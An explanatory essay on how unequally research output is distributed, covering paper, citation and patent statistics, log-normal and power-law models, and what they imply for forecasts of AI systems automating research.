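# How much researchers differ in productivity, and how many median researchers one top researcher is worth

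## What it means to say one researcher is worth many

Research productivity is the amount of useful new work a researcher produces in a given time. A few researchers have many times more papers, citations or patents than the typical member of their field. The differences also show up in pay at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, puts the pay of the most sought-after researchers at more than ten times that of most of their colleagues.

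People often describe such gaps by saying that one top researcher is "worth" ten or a hundred ordinary ones. The phrase needs a more exact meaning now that AI systems do research work. Suppose a company has an AI system that does the job of its median researcher, the person in the middle when the company ranks its research staff. The company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Matching one of its best researchers might take ten copies or a thousand, or no number might be enough.

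Forecasters of AI progress need to know how many median researchers a top researcher is worth because AI systems may pass through the human range, and the width of that range affects how fast research would go at each end. If the best people are only slightly better than the median, a median-level system would bring most of the speed-up that human-level research can bring, but if they are a hundred times better, most of it would come later. Epoch AI notes that in that second case, simulating a top researcher would help far more than simulating an average one.

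Some forecasters also use the gap between median and top researchers to define an AI milestone. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one that exceeds the best human at an AI company by twice the gap between the company's median and best researchers, measured in logarithms. This squares the ratio between the best and median researchers, so a modest disagreement about the ratio becomes a large one about the milestone. If the best researcher's work is worth 4 times the median researcher's, the milestone is 16 times the best researcher. If the ratio is 10, the milestone is 100 times the best researcher.

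### Taste and compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI software research into two activities that a top researcher could be better at, selecting experiments and implementing them. Selection covers having ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results, while implementation covers writing the code, running it and monitoring it. Skill at selection is commonly called research taste. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from the same forecasting group, describes research taste as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

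Taste matters so much because experiments use up experiment compute, the scarce computing power a laboratory has for trying out ideas. Eli Lifland explained the connection in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety. A laboratory with unlimited coding labour gains a good deal, but it soon finds itself waiting for the same computers to run experiments that it chooses no better than before. Better taste multiplies the value the laboratory gets from that compute. Lifland's model defines five times the taste as five times the value from each unit of experiment compute.

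Hiring a thousand more median researchers doesn't give a laboratory more compute for experiments, which is one reason to doubt that quantity can replace quality. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar gets insights from three of the ten, and a merely very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because the example assumes they all find the same two insights. If they have different blind spots, a large enough group will probably find the third insight too.

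### Four ratios

"Worth many" can refer to at least four different numbers, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. A laboratory has nine researchers and a fixed stock of computers. Ada is the best of the nine, and Ben, who ranks fifth, is the median.

Over five years Ada, the top researcher, wrote 12 papers and Ben, the median researcher, wrote 3. The output ratio is the top researcher's measured output divided by the median researcher's, so here it is 4. Ada earns $6 million a year and Ben earns $500,000, so the pay ratio is 12.

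The pace ratio is how many times faster an organisation would progress if all its researchers were top rather than median. Nine Adas would share the same computers and pursue some of the same ideas, so suppose they would progress 3 times as fast as nine Bens. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked researchers for roughly this ratio, by having them compare a company where everyone is as good as its best person with one where everyone is as good as its median person.

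The last quantity is the headcount equivalent, the factor by which a staff of Bens would have to grow to keep up with the Adas. It need not equal the pace ratio, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team may repeat the first team's discovery, and the second copy of a discovery is mostly worthless. Suppose this laboratory needs nine times the staff to triple its pace. Its headcount equivalent is then 9, and matching nine Adas takes 81 Bens.

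So Ada is worth four Bens by output, twelve by pay, three by pace and nine by headcount, and all four figures are calculated correctly. "Headcount equivalent" can also mean how many Bens would add as much progress as one Ada who joins the existing staff, which gives a fifth number. Ada might redirect everyone's work for the better, or she might find no free computers to use.

Pay is the least reliable of these guides to ability. Epoch AI argues that a researcher only twice as good as the median could earn far more than twice as much, because their improvements reach all of a product's nearly one billion users. Economists call this the superstar effect.

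### The shape of the gap

A ratio compares only two people, so researchers who study productivity usually describe the whole distribution, which often has one of two shapes.

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This happens when many independent factors multiply. Suppose research output depends on eight skills, and one person is 20% better than the median at each. That person produces 20% more than the median if the skills add up, but 4.3 times as much (1.2 to the eighth power) if they multiply. *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of the evidence by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise reports that abilities tend to give a distribution with a long upper tail when they multiply and a fairly thin one when they add.

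The width of a log-normal distribution depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. A person z standard deviations above the median on that log scale produces exp(zσ) times the median output. The 99.9th percentile (the best one in a thousand) lies at z = 3.09. With σ = 0.42, that person produces exp(3.09 × 0.42), or about 3.7 times the median. With σ = 1, the multiple is about 22. The first example uses σ = 0.42 because Lifland assumed a multiple of 3.7 for the gap in research taste until the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised it to 4.

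In a power law, the number of people above a given level of output falls as a fixed power of that level. With an exponent of 2, doubling the level leaves a quarter as many people above it, however high the level is. A log-normal tail eventually falls faster. Power laws usually describe only the people above some minimum, so the "median" of a power law is the median of that upper group.

A third measure, the top share, is the fraction of all output that comes from the top 1% of researchers, or from some other stated fraction. It works for distributions of any shape. If everyone were equal, the top 1% would produce 1% of the output. In their literature review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd recommend this measure because it shows how heavy-tailed a distribution is, not just whether it is heavy-tailed. For a log-normal, the share of the top 1% is Φ(σ − 2.33),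 where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| | Log-normal, σ = 0.42 | Log-normal, σ = 1 | Power law, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile ÷ median | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 99th percentile ÷ median | 2.7 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 99.9th percentile ÷ median | 3.7 | 22 | 22 |
| Best one in a million ÷ median | 7.4 | 116 | 707 |
| Share of output from the top 1% | 3% | 9% | 10% |

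The top researchers' share of total output can be small even when individuals differ greatly. With σ = 1, the best person in a thousand produces 22 times the median, but the top 1% together produce only about a tenth of the total.

The two right-hand columns match at the 99.9th percentile but differ by a factor of six at one in a million. Daniel and Todd warn that log-normals and power laws can fit the same observations almost equally well yet give very different estimates beyond them. A sample of a few thousand researchers includes only a handful above the 99.9th percentile, so claims about the best researcher in the world depend heavily on which distribution someone chooses.

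### Which median?

Each of these ratios depends on which group of researchers is being compared. The median employee of a leading AI laboratory has passed a hiring process that rejected most of the field, and may be an outstanding researcher by standards elsewhere.

If researchers' output in a field is log-normal with σ = 1 and a laboratory hires exactly the field's top 1%, the laboratory's median researcher is at the field's 99.5th percentile and produces 13 times the field's median. A researcher at the laboratory's 99.9th percentile is in the top 1 in 100,000 of the field and produces 71 times the field's median. The ratio of the 99.9th percentile to the median is therefore 71 divided by 13, or about 5.4, within the laboratory, compared with 22 across the field. This top researcher is worth 71 of the field's median researchers, or about 5 of the laboratory's.

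Daniel and Todd point out that in a power law, by contrast, the top shares do not depend on where the tail starts. The ratios don't either, so with an exponent of 2, the gap inside the laboratory would be 22, the same as outside.

Real hiring never follows such a clean cutoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat skill within an AI company as log-normal, but based on salaries, they suspect that the hiring threshold compresses the lower half of the distribution, leaving the lowest-ranked researcher closer to the median than the median is to the best. They left this effect out of their forecast for lack of time. Selection might also widen gaps. Daniel and Todd suggest that in an elite group, early success has had more opportunity to lead to further success, which would amplify initially small differences.

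The comparison group can also change within a single forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure their superintelligent AI researcher against the median researcher at one company, but they define full superintelligence by the gap between the best and the median professional across a field. If hiring narrows the gap within a company, the field-wide gap is the larger of the two.

### Looking back and looking ahead

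Luck may explain much of a gap in past output. 80,000 Hours gives the lottery as the extreme case, where winnings are very unequal even though every ticket had the same chance. Daniel and Todd therefore distinguish *ex post* performance (who turned out to produce the most) from *ex ante* performance (who could have been expected to, given the evidence available in advance). Someone deciding whom to hire needs to estimate *ex ante* performance. So does a forecaster, because an AI system that matched a top researcher would have that researcher's skill but not their past luck.

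A top researcher's lead over the median can be much larger in past output than in expected future output. Suppose output is skill multiplied by luck, and the two are independent and log-normal. The variances of their logarithms add, so if the standard deviation of the logarithm (σ) is 0.42 for skill and 0.91 for luck, it is about 1 for output. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile of past output then produced 22 times the median, but one at the 99.9th percentile of skill will on average produce only 3.7 times as much as a researcher of median skill.

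Even that assumes an employer can observe skill directly, and one who sees only the record should expect less. If luck in the next period is independent of past luck, a researcher whose past output was 22 times the median will on average produce about 1.7 times as much as a researcher with a median record, because such an extreme result was probably mostly luck. A longer record is a better guide because luck tends to average out over many projects, while the effect of lasting skill remains.

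## How unequally papers and citations are spread

The oldest statistical law of research output comes from a count of chemists. In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926), Lotka counted the entries under every name beginning with A or B in the 1907 to 1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all current work in chemistry. He left out companies and credited each joint paper only to its senior author. Of the 6,891 chemists, 3,991 had one entry, 1,059 had two and 493 had three. The most prolific, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346.

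Lotka described the pattern with an inverse-square law, in which the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two (100 ÷ 4) and 11 have three (100 ÷ 9). The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or 1.64, so authors with a single paper should make up 61% of the total (1 ÷ 1.64). They made up 58% of the chemists. Lotka repeated the count on a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions, and 59% of its 1,325 physicists appeared once.

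The median chemist in the index had one paper. The chemist at the 99th percentile had 31, and the one at the 99.9th had 80, or 80 times the median. The top 1% of names accounted for 16% of all entries.

### Price's square root

Lotka's law can't hold for the most prolific authors, because it implies that the top author out of a million would have written about 600,000 papers. Under the law, the number of authors with exactly n papers falls as 1/n², so the number with at least n papers falls only as 1/n. This corresponds to an exponent of 1 rather than 2 in the power laws described earlier, which count the people above a given level.

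Lotka fitted the law only to authors with up to 30 papers, because too few authors had written more than that for the counts to be steady. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, calculate that this cutoff excluded a sixth of the papers in the chemistry data. They also point out that Lotka identified the power law by fitting a straight line to points on logarithmic axes, a method statisticians now consider unreliable.

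The historian of science Derek de Solla Price claimed in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) that the number of authors who produce half of the literature is about the square root of the total number of authors. In a country with a million publishing scientists, about 1,000 would write half the papers.

De Solla Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) derives the share of papers written by the most productive authors. If P/n out of P authors have at least n papers each, the author ranked r has about P/r papers. The top r authors together have P(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r) papers, or roughly P ln r, and all P authors together have roughly P ln P. The top r authors' share is therefore about ln r ÷ ln P, which equals one half when r is the square root of P.

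This only works if the exponent stays at 1 all the way to the top, and in Lotka's own table it doesn't. Of the 6,891 chemists in the table, the 83 most prolific (the square root of the total) wrote 18% of the papers. The top 600 or so, about 9% of the chemists, wrote half. Glänzel and Schubert, in *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"* (1985), derived a distribution that obeys the square-root law exactly and found no empirical support for it as a model of publication.

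De Solla Price had noticed that the number of authors in Lotka's data falls faster at the highest outputs, with an exponent nearer 2. An exponent of 2 would give the most prolific of a million authors about 1,000 papers. An exponent of 1.7 would give 3,400, which is close to the record de Solla Price knew of, 3,904 papers by the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.7 therefore cuts the top author's expected output from 600,000 papers to a few thousand.

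Lotka's inverse square law doesn't hold in every field. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021), a study of the literature on artificial intelligence, reviews earlier tests of the law. One proposed an inverse fourth power for library science, and another found that the law didn't apply to nutrition research in Bangladesh. In computer science, the inverse square did hold once the data covered enough journals. Coile, in *Lotka's Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, redid the calculations behind claims that the law held in the humanities and in map librarianship, and found that it held in neither.

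### Citations to single papers

Counting papers gives a forgotten note the same weight as a landmark discovery, so researchers also count citations. *How Popular is Your Paper?* (Redner, 1998) examined 783,339 papers published in 1981 and the citations they had received by June 1997. Of these papers, 368,110 (47%) had no citations, and more than 80% had ten or fewer. Only 64 had more than 1,000, and the most cited had 8,907.

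Redner found that no single curve described the whole range, but that the upper tail looked like a power law. There were 282 papers with more than 500 citations and 64 with more than 1,000, so doubling the level left about a quarter as many papers. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2 for papers above a level. (Redner's published figure is 3, because it describes papers at an exact level, as Lotka's does.)

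Raw counts like these mix fields with very different citation habits, and they favour older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. In *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time and discipline* (2010), Petersen, Wang and Stanley corrected for this in about 350,000 articles from six leading journals. They divided each article's citations by the average for the same journal and year, then split the result equally among the co-authors. This extended a method that Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano had applied to single papers. For example, if a paper with four authors has 200 citations and the average for its journal and year is 50, each author gets one "citation share".

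The rescaled curves for the six journals nearly coincided, and the exponent for single papers was still about 2, so mixing fields and years does not fully explain the heavy tail. When Petersen and colleagues added up each author's shares within a journal, the exponent was about 1.5, which is a heavier tail. Doubling the threshold reduces the number of authors above it to 35% of what it was, compared with 25% for papers, so outstanding careers are more common than the number of outstanding papers would suggest.

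### Log-normal, power law or heavier still

Researchers disagree about the shape of the citation tail. Redner later studied 353,268 papers in the *Physical Review* journals and favoured a log-normal distribution. *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions* (Golosovsky and Solomon, 2012) fitted both a log-normal and a power law to the same papers and found that the data lay between the two curves.

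Golosovsky and Solomon then assembled a larger set of 418,438 physics papers published in the 1980s, with citations counted up to 2008. The log-normal curve did not fit papers with more than 400 citations. The power law fit up to about 1,000 citations, but above that level, 190 papers had more citations than either curve predicted. They call these papers runaways.

Sample size largely explains why earlier studies disagreed. According to Golosovsky and Solomon, both curves fit equally well in a set of about 1,000 papers. The power law fits better at about 10,000, and the runaways become visible only in larger sets. Counting citations over a longer period also changes the tail, because the most successful papers still gain citations decades later. De Solla Price had remarked in 1965 that the candidate laws were all reasonable approximations to each other over the ranges studied by then.

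The log-normal and power-law curves for the *Physical Review* papers diverge at the top, as such curves generally do. For the most cited paper in 1,000, the log-normal gives about 250 citations and the power law about 240. For the most cited in a million, they give 2,700 and 6,300, and for the most cited in 100 million, 9,100 and 54,000. The choice of curve therefore matters little for comparisons within a company of 3,000 people, but a great deal for an AI system some distance beyond the best human.

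Counts of papers per author tend to have lighter tails than a power law. Delabays and Tyloo (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, counted how many papers each author had published in each of 14 journals. A plain power law failed their test in all 14. A power law that bends downward at high counts passed in three journals, another skewed curve passed in two, and nothing they tried fit the other nine. They reproduced the general shape with a model in which authors who have published more are more likely to publish again and every career eventually ends.

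A limit of that kind makes sense for papers, because a person can write only so many in a working life, while a paper can go on collecting citations long after its authors have retired. But it isn't settled that papers have such a limit. Petersen and colleagues, who divided credit for each paper among its authors, fitted a log-normal to most authors and a power law to roughly the top 8%.

### Papers beside citations

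The gap among established scientists is much smaller than in Lotka's figures. Daniel and Todd simulated the careers of a million scientists at a time, using log-normal curves that Sinatra and colleagues had fitted to the records of 2,887 physicists. The top 1% of simulated scientists received 7.2% of all citations and wrote 4.0% of all papers. At the 99.9th percentile, the output ratio was 14 for citations and 5.9 for papers.

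Daniel and Todd report that the top 1% of workers in "medium-complexity" jobs, such as cooks, produce 3.7% of total output. This figure seems to be twice what it should be, and it would make scientists' papers look hardly more concentrated than cooks' work. The top 1% would have to average 3.7 times the mean, but in the same fit even the best worker in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times the median. A bell curve with the spread Daniel and Todd report for these jobs, a standard deviation of 32% of the mean, gives the top 1% about 1.9% of output.

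| | 99th percentile ÷ median | 99.9th percentile ÷ median | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, all chemists in Lotka's index | 31 | 80 | 16% |
| Papers, Lotka's chemists with 10 or more | 6 | too few people | 7% |
| Papers, long-career scientists | 3.8 | 5.9 | 4.0% |
| Citations, long-career scientists | 7.5 | 14 | 7.2% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9% |

The ratio for papers at the 99.9th percentile is 80 in one row and 5.9 in another, mainly because the samples include different kinds of people. Sinatra and colleagues included only scientists with at least ten papers, a career of at least 20 years and a paper at least every five years. Lotka included everyone whose name appeared in the index even once, and most of those people were probably not full-time researchers for the whole decade. Some had left chemistry after a thesis, and others were just starting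 when the index ended.

De Solla Price called such authors transients and thought they might make up two-thirds of all authors. He and a colleague, Gürsey, had found that authors differ more in how many years they keep publishing than in how fast they publish. Much of Lotka's gap therefore comes from differences in career length.

The second row of the table shows the effect within Lotka's own data. It leaves out everyone with fewer than ten papers, so 484 chemists remain, with a median of 16 papers. The 99th percentile rises to 95 papers, but falls from 31 times the median to 6 times.

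The long-career figures are the better guide to how many median researchers one top researcher is worth, since a laboratory's median employee does research for a living. These figures probably understate the gap somewhat, because the entry rules exclude people who worked as researchers for years but published little, and including them would lower the median.

Price's square root law looks even less plausible for long-career scientists. Under the law, the top 1,000 of a million scientists, or 0.1%, would write half the papers. In Daniel and Todd's figures, the top 0.1% of long-career scientists write 0.6% of the papers and receive 1.3% of the citations.

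### How well the counts measure research

All of these ratios depend on how a study divides the credit for joint work. Lotka credited each joint paper to one senior author, and he warned that the highest totals, such as Abderhalden's 346, were not one person's unassisted work. Delabays and Tyloo gave every author full credit for every paper. In two physics journals, this produced spikes in the number of authors at certain high paper counts, which they traced to ATLAS and CMS, two very large experiments at the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Someone in one of those collaborations can have a long list of papers without having led any of the research.

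Equal shares deal with that problem, but Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that an equal split takes credit from the people who contributed most and gives it to those who contributed least. If top researchers usually do more than their share, the method makes them look closer to the median than they are. Honorary authorship, naming someone who contributed little or nothing, has the opposite effect. A laboratory head who is named on every paper from the lab will look extraordinarily productive under full counting, and quite productive even under equal shares.

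Field size also affects citations, because a paper in a large field has more readers who could cite it. Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its journal and year removes much of this effect. But it also removes any real difference in quality between journals, since an average paper in one journal then counts as much as an average paper in another.

Even a fair count of papers would not measure their value. De Solla Price guessed that the small group he credited with half of all papers produced 70 to 80% of the important content. He gave no data, but if the group's share of important content does exceed its share of papers, paper counts understate the gap between top and median researchers.

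Citations might overstate how much researchers differ. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, built a toy model in which all scientists have the same ability. Papers differ only in their past luck, and each citation makes another more likely. The chance that a paper stops being cited after a given number of citations is 1/(ak + b), where k is that number plus one, and a and b are constants. The distribution of citations then has a power-law tail with exponent 1/a, so setting a to 0.5 reproduces the exponent of 2 that Redner found in real papers.

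Klebanov and Kuvaeva's model shows that a heavy tail in citation counts could arise without any differences in ability, so the tail alone doesn't prove that such differences exist. They conclude that citation counts seem meaningless as an indicator of scientific value, but the model can't establish this because it doesn't show that real tails arose this way.

Some evidence from real papers points to lasting differences between them. Golosovsky and Solomon selected 89 physics papers from 1984 that all had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008 their totals ranged from 40 to 2,254. Papers that did well one year tended to do well the next, and among those with more than 1,000 citations the correlation between successive years was above 0.9. If only past citations and yearly luck mattered, good years would be spread more or less at random among papers with the same total.

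It is harder to say whether the lasting difference is scientific quality. The paper that reached 2,254 citations set out a method for calculating the properties of metals, which other physicists could apply to their own problems. A high count may partly reflect how many people can use a result, rather than how good a researcher it took to find it.

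## How unequally patents are spread among inventors

Much of the research done in companies is never published in a journal, so economists who study industrial researchers usually count patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. Each patent lists its inventors, its application date, the earlier patents it cites, and usually an assignee, which is the company or institution that owns it.

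### From patents to careers

American patents identify inventors only by name, city and state, so anyone studying inventors' careers has to work out which records belong to the same person. Mistakenly splitting a prolific inventor's patents between two people hides how productive that inventor is, while merging the records of two people who share a name makes them look like one highly productive inventor.

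Akcigit and Goldschlag (2025), in *Measuring the Characteristics and Employment Dynamics of U.S. Inventors*, matched inventors to census and employment records. A name and a place often fit several people, so Akcigit and Goldschlag also looked for companies that matched the patent's assignee and checked which of those people had worked for one. This produced two-thirds of their matches. Most of the others were inventors whose name and home town fitted only one person.

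The linked data cover 93% of the 4.9 million entries for US-based inventors on patents granted since 2000. The patents behind the unmatched entries had about half as many citations as those behind the matched ones, so the data slightly under-represent ordinary inventors.

In *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked 1.2 million inventors to their US tax returns, which show their incomes. These inventors were 88% of everyone who applied for or received a US patent between 1996 and 2014.

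Economists use citations to separate important patents from minor ones, as they do with papers. Akcigit and Goldschlag count only citations from the first five years after a patent is granted, so that old and recent patents are treated alike. They also exclude citations from patents with the same owner.

### The most prolific inventors

Narin (1994) reports in *Patent Bibliometrics* that, over eight years at Xerox, 119 inventors had one semiconductor patent, 16 had two, 10 had three, and the most prolific had 18. Lotka's inverse-square law would predict about 30 inventors with two patents and 13 with three, so the numbers fell faster than the law implies. Narin found the same general pattern at AT&T, Fuji Electric and Matsushita, and suggests that patents may be somewhat less concentrated than papers. In 43 German chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering companies, a very small group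 of key inventors accounted for most of the patented technology.

National records cover far more people. The median inventor in Bell and colleagues' data applied for one patent between 1996 and 2012 and received one citation. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) followed 1.87 million inventors from eight countries through US patents from 1977 to 2000. The top 1% of inventors, ranked by total citations to their patents, averaged 54 patents, compared with 3.5 for inventors below the top 5%.

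| | Typical inventor | Average in the top 1% | Ratio | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, eight countries | 3.5 (mean below the top 5%) | 54 | 15 | about 11% |
| Citations, eight countries | 11 (median) | 1,019 | 93 | 24% |
| Yearly income, US inventors aged 40 to 50 | $114,000 (median) | about $4.2 million | 37 | 22% |

Some of these figures follow from published averages. For example, inventors averaged 42 citations each and the top 1% averaged 1,019, or 24 times the mean, so the top 1% received 24% of all citations.

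The table's ratios for output and pay are larger than the ratios at the 99th percentile because a few extreme cases pull up the average of the top 1%. An inventor at the 99th percentile of income earned $1.6 million a year, or 14 times the median, while the top 1% earned an average of 37 times the median.

Inventors look far more unequal than the long-career scientists described earlier, among whom the top 1% received 7.2% of citations. Much of the difference probably comes from who is in the sample. *Human Capital, Firm Capabilities, and Innovation* (Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters, 2017) identified 2.9 million inventors in US patents granted between 1973 and 2010, and 57% of them patented in only one year. Many of these one-year inventors, like the chemists who appeared once in Lotka's index, probably did not do research for a living. The 93-fold gap in citations is therefore between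 top inventors and a median inventor who may have been an engineer who had a single good idea.

Inventors' incomes are less unequal than their citation counts. Patent royalties make up less than 3% of income, even for inventors with highly cited patents. Bell and colleagues found that inventors with patents in the top 1% by citations earned more than $1 million a year in their forties. Below that level, citations explain less of the gap in pay. Akcigit and Goldschlag compared inventors of similar age in the same industry and in companies of similar age and size. The best-paid tenth produced patents with just over 50% more citations than the worst-paid tenth.

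### What a patent is worth

Citations measure influence on later inventors, which may differ a good deal from economic value. Value can be estimated from renewal fees instead. In many European countries, a patent's owner must pay a regular fee to keep it in force, and the fee rises as the patent ages. If 30% of owners stop paying when the fee reaches €500, those patents were presumably worth less than €500 a year to them. Repeating this for each age and fee gives an estimate of how value is distributed. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990) reviews several such estimates.

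*Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reproduces estimates that the economist Ariel Pakes published in 1986 for three countries. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| | Bottom half's share of value | Top 10%'s share of value | Average top-10% patent ÷ average bottom-half patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.8% | 69% | 188 |
| United Kingdom | 3.3% | 56% | 86 |
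| Germany | 7.3% | 47% | 32 |

The German figures cover only granted patents, while the French and British ones cover all applications. This may be one reason value looks less concentrated in Germany.

One patent can be worth more than all of an inventor's others combined. If an inventor's ten patents followed the French distribution of value, the best one would hold 69% of the total and the worst five together less than 2%, although a count would weight all ten equally. Most inventors with ten patents have nothing that valuable, because a few exceptional patents account for much of the top tenth's share. Inventors in the top 1% hold 54 patents on average. In France and the United Kingdom, an average patent from the top tenth is worth more than 54 average patents from the bottom half.

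Citations are less concentrated within a career. Top-1% inventors' most cited patents averaged 147 citations each, about 14% of the group's average career total.

Renewal fees are a poor guide to the value of the most valuable patents, because owners would pay almost any fee to keep them. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, therefore asked owners directly what their patents were worth. They studied German patents applied for in 1977 and renewed for the full term. Even among these patents, the most valuable ones held a large fraction of the total value. A log-normal distribution fitted the values better than a power law.

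In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) compared eight data sets on the returns to innovation. The top 10% of each set captured between 48% and 93% of the total returns. According to Scherer, two of the sets measured profits on new drugs rather than patents, covering 98 drugs from the 1970s and 66 from the early 1980s.

If each set were log-normal, these shares would correspond to a σ between 1.2 and 2.8. An innovation at the 99th percentile would then be worth between 18 and about 600 times the median one, and the top 1% would account for between 14% and 67% of the value. By comparison, the top 1% of inventors hold about 11% of the patents. Scherer and Harhoff add that when returns are this skewed, even a large portfolio of projects does not average out the uncertainty. Likewise, the total monetary value of an inventor's patents over a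 career may depend heavily on whether one of them was very valuable, and so partly on luck.

Researchers also estimate a patent's value from changes in the company's share price. If a company worth $10 billion rises 0.1% more than the market when news of a patent arrives, investors apparently value the patent at about $10 million. Kogan and colleagues developed estimates of this kind, and Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2018), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, extended them to patents without a usable stock-price reaction, based on the characteristics of the company and the application. But share prices also move for many other reasons. A patent that investors already expected may hardly move the price, and if a company receives several patents on one day, the price change doesn't show how much each is worth.

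In Finland between 1998 and 2012, inventors received only 7.9% of the gains from invention that went to people in their companies, according to *On the Returns to Invention Within Firms*. Entrepreneurs received 44.6%, and other workers the rest.

### Inventor or employer?

An inventor may be prolific because their company has good equipment, good colleagues and a large budget. Job changes help to separate the employer's effect from the inventor's own. The more an inventor's output changes after a move, the more it probably depends on the employer rather than the person.

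Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters explain the method with three inventors. Anna has two patents at company X, and Carl has three at company Y. Carl looks more productive, but Y may be a better place to invent. Bea produced four patents at X, then moved to Y and produced six, so the method credits Y with two extra patents. Subtracting these from Carl's three leaves him with one, which puts him below Anna. (The names are added here; the numbers are theirs.)

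The example also shows that a few moves can greatly affect the estimates. If Bea just had a lucky year at Y, the two companies are equally good and Carl deserves credit for all three of his patents. Luck tends to average out for large companies because many people move between them, but the estimate for a small company may depend on only a few inventors.

Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues applied the method to listed US companies, using inventors who had patented in at least four different years. Lasting differences between inventors explained 23 to 29% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in yearly patents, while lasting differences between companies explained 3 to 5%. The model also included company size, age and research spending, but more than half of the variance remained unexplained.

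*Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) estimates that inventors matter 5 to 10 times as much as companies. An earlier version, from 2017, put the figure at 4 to 5 overall, nearly 17 in computing, and about 6 in chemicals, drugs and medical instruments, where inventors depend more on specialised laboratories.

These ratios compare variances, which makes the difference look larger than it is. A ratio of 5 to 10 in variance is a ratio of 2.2 to 3.2 in standard deviation. Replacing an average inventor with one who is a standard deviation better would therefore change output two to three times as much as replacing an average employer with one that is a standard deviation better.

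*The role of human capital* (Liu, Mao and Tian, 2023) reached a similar result with 204,678 inventors at 5,722 companies between 1970 and 2003. Inventors mattered six to eight times as much as companies for the number of patents and the citations per patent. But the two mattered about equally for whether inventors explored new areas or built on what they already knew. Companies therefore seem to influence the direction of research more than how much each person produces.

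An inventor's past output also predicts later output, but less than proportionally. In the 2017 study, inventors with a 1% higher past yearly average produced 0.43 to 0.76% more patents in a later year in which they patented. If the same relationship holds for large gaps, an inventor with ten times another's past average would produce about 2.7 to 5.8 times as many patents in such a year. For inventors who changed employers, the relationship weakened just after the move, then recovered to nearly the same strength as for those who stayed.

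### Who moves, and why

The method assumes that when and where inventors move is unrelated to changes in their productivity. This assumption fails if people move just as their output is about to change, or choose an employer that suits them unusually well. It can still hold when good inventors cluster in particular companies. *Economic Growth when Knowledge is Concentrated* (Guccione and Roldan-Blanco, 2026) finds such clustering, with companies that face strong competition employing more productive inventors.

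Some moves do look badly timed for the method. In German data, Harhoff, Heller and Momtaz (2024), in *Inventor Returns and Mobility*, found that inventors are more likely to move just before a patent filing than shortly after it. If an inventor had the idea in the old job, the method wrongly treats it as output of the new one. (Harhoff, Heller and Momtaz also found that company and industry explain more than half of the variation in what inventors earn from their inventions, so an inventor's rewards seem to depend on the employer more than the number of patents does.)

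Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues acknowledge the direction of any bias is unclear. They re-estimated the effects in successive ten-year windows and used each window to predict the next year's moves. Less productive inventors were more likely to move, perhaps because some had lost their jobs. The most productive tended to join companies with strong inventors but weak capabilities of their own. Part of this last pattern could be an artefact, because whenever the method overestimates a company's contribution, it underestimates that of the company's inventors.

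Liu and colleagues tested the assumption more directly and found that the fit between particular inventors and companies added little explanatory power. Inventors also remained more important than companies, whether the inventors moved to similar companies or very different ones. These tests make it unlikely that selective moves explain the whole result, but they can't rule out some bias. Unexpected deaths provide a cleaner test because nobody chooses when they happen.

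Even if the estimate is correct, the inventor's contribution includes skill and anything else that follows a person from job to job, such as a reputation, a senior position or a network of collaborators. Resources could still be important even though the company effect is small, because that effect only measures differences among listed companies that already patent. It is little evidence of how a top inventor would do without a laboratory.

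### What patent counts miss

The patents that Akcigit and Goldschlag matched to people had 2.8 inventors on average, so counting patents per inventor requires a rule for dividing credit. Liu and colleagues gave each named inventor full credit for a patent, and their results held when they split the credit evenly instead. An even split changes the ratio between two inventors only if one of them works in larger teams than the other, and it doesn't show who had the idea.

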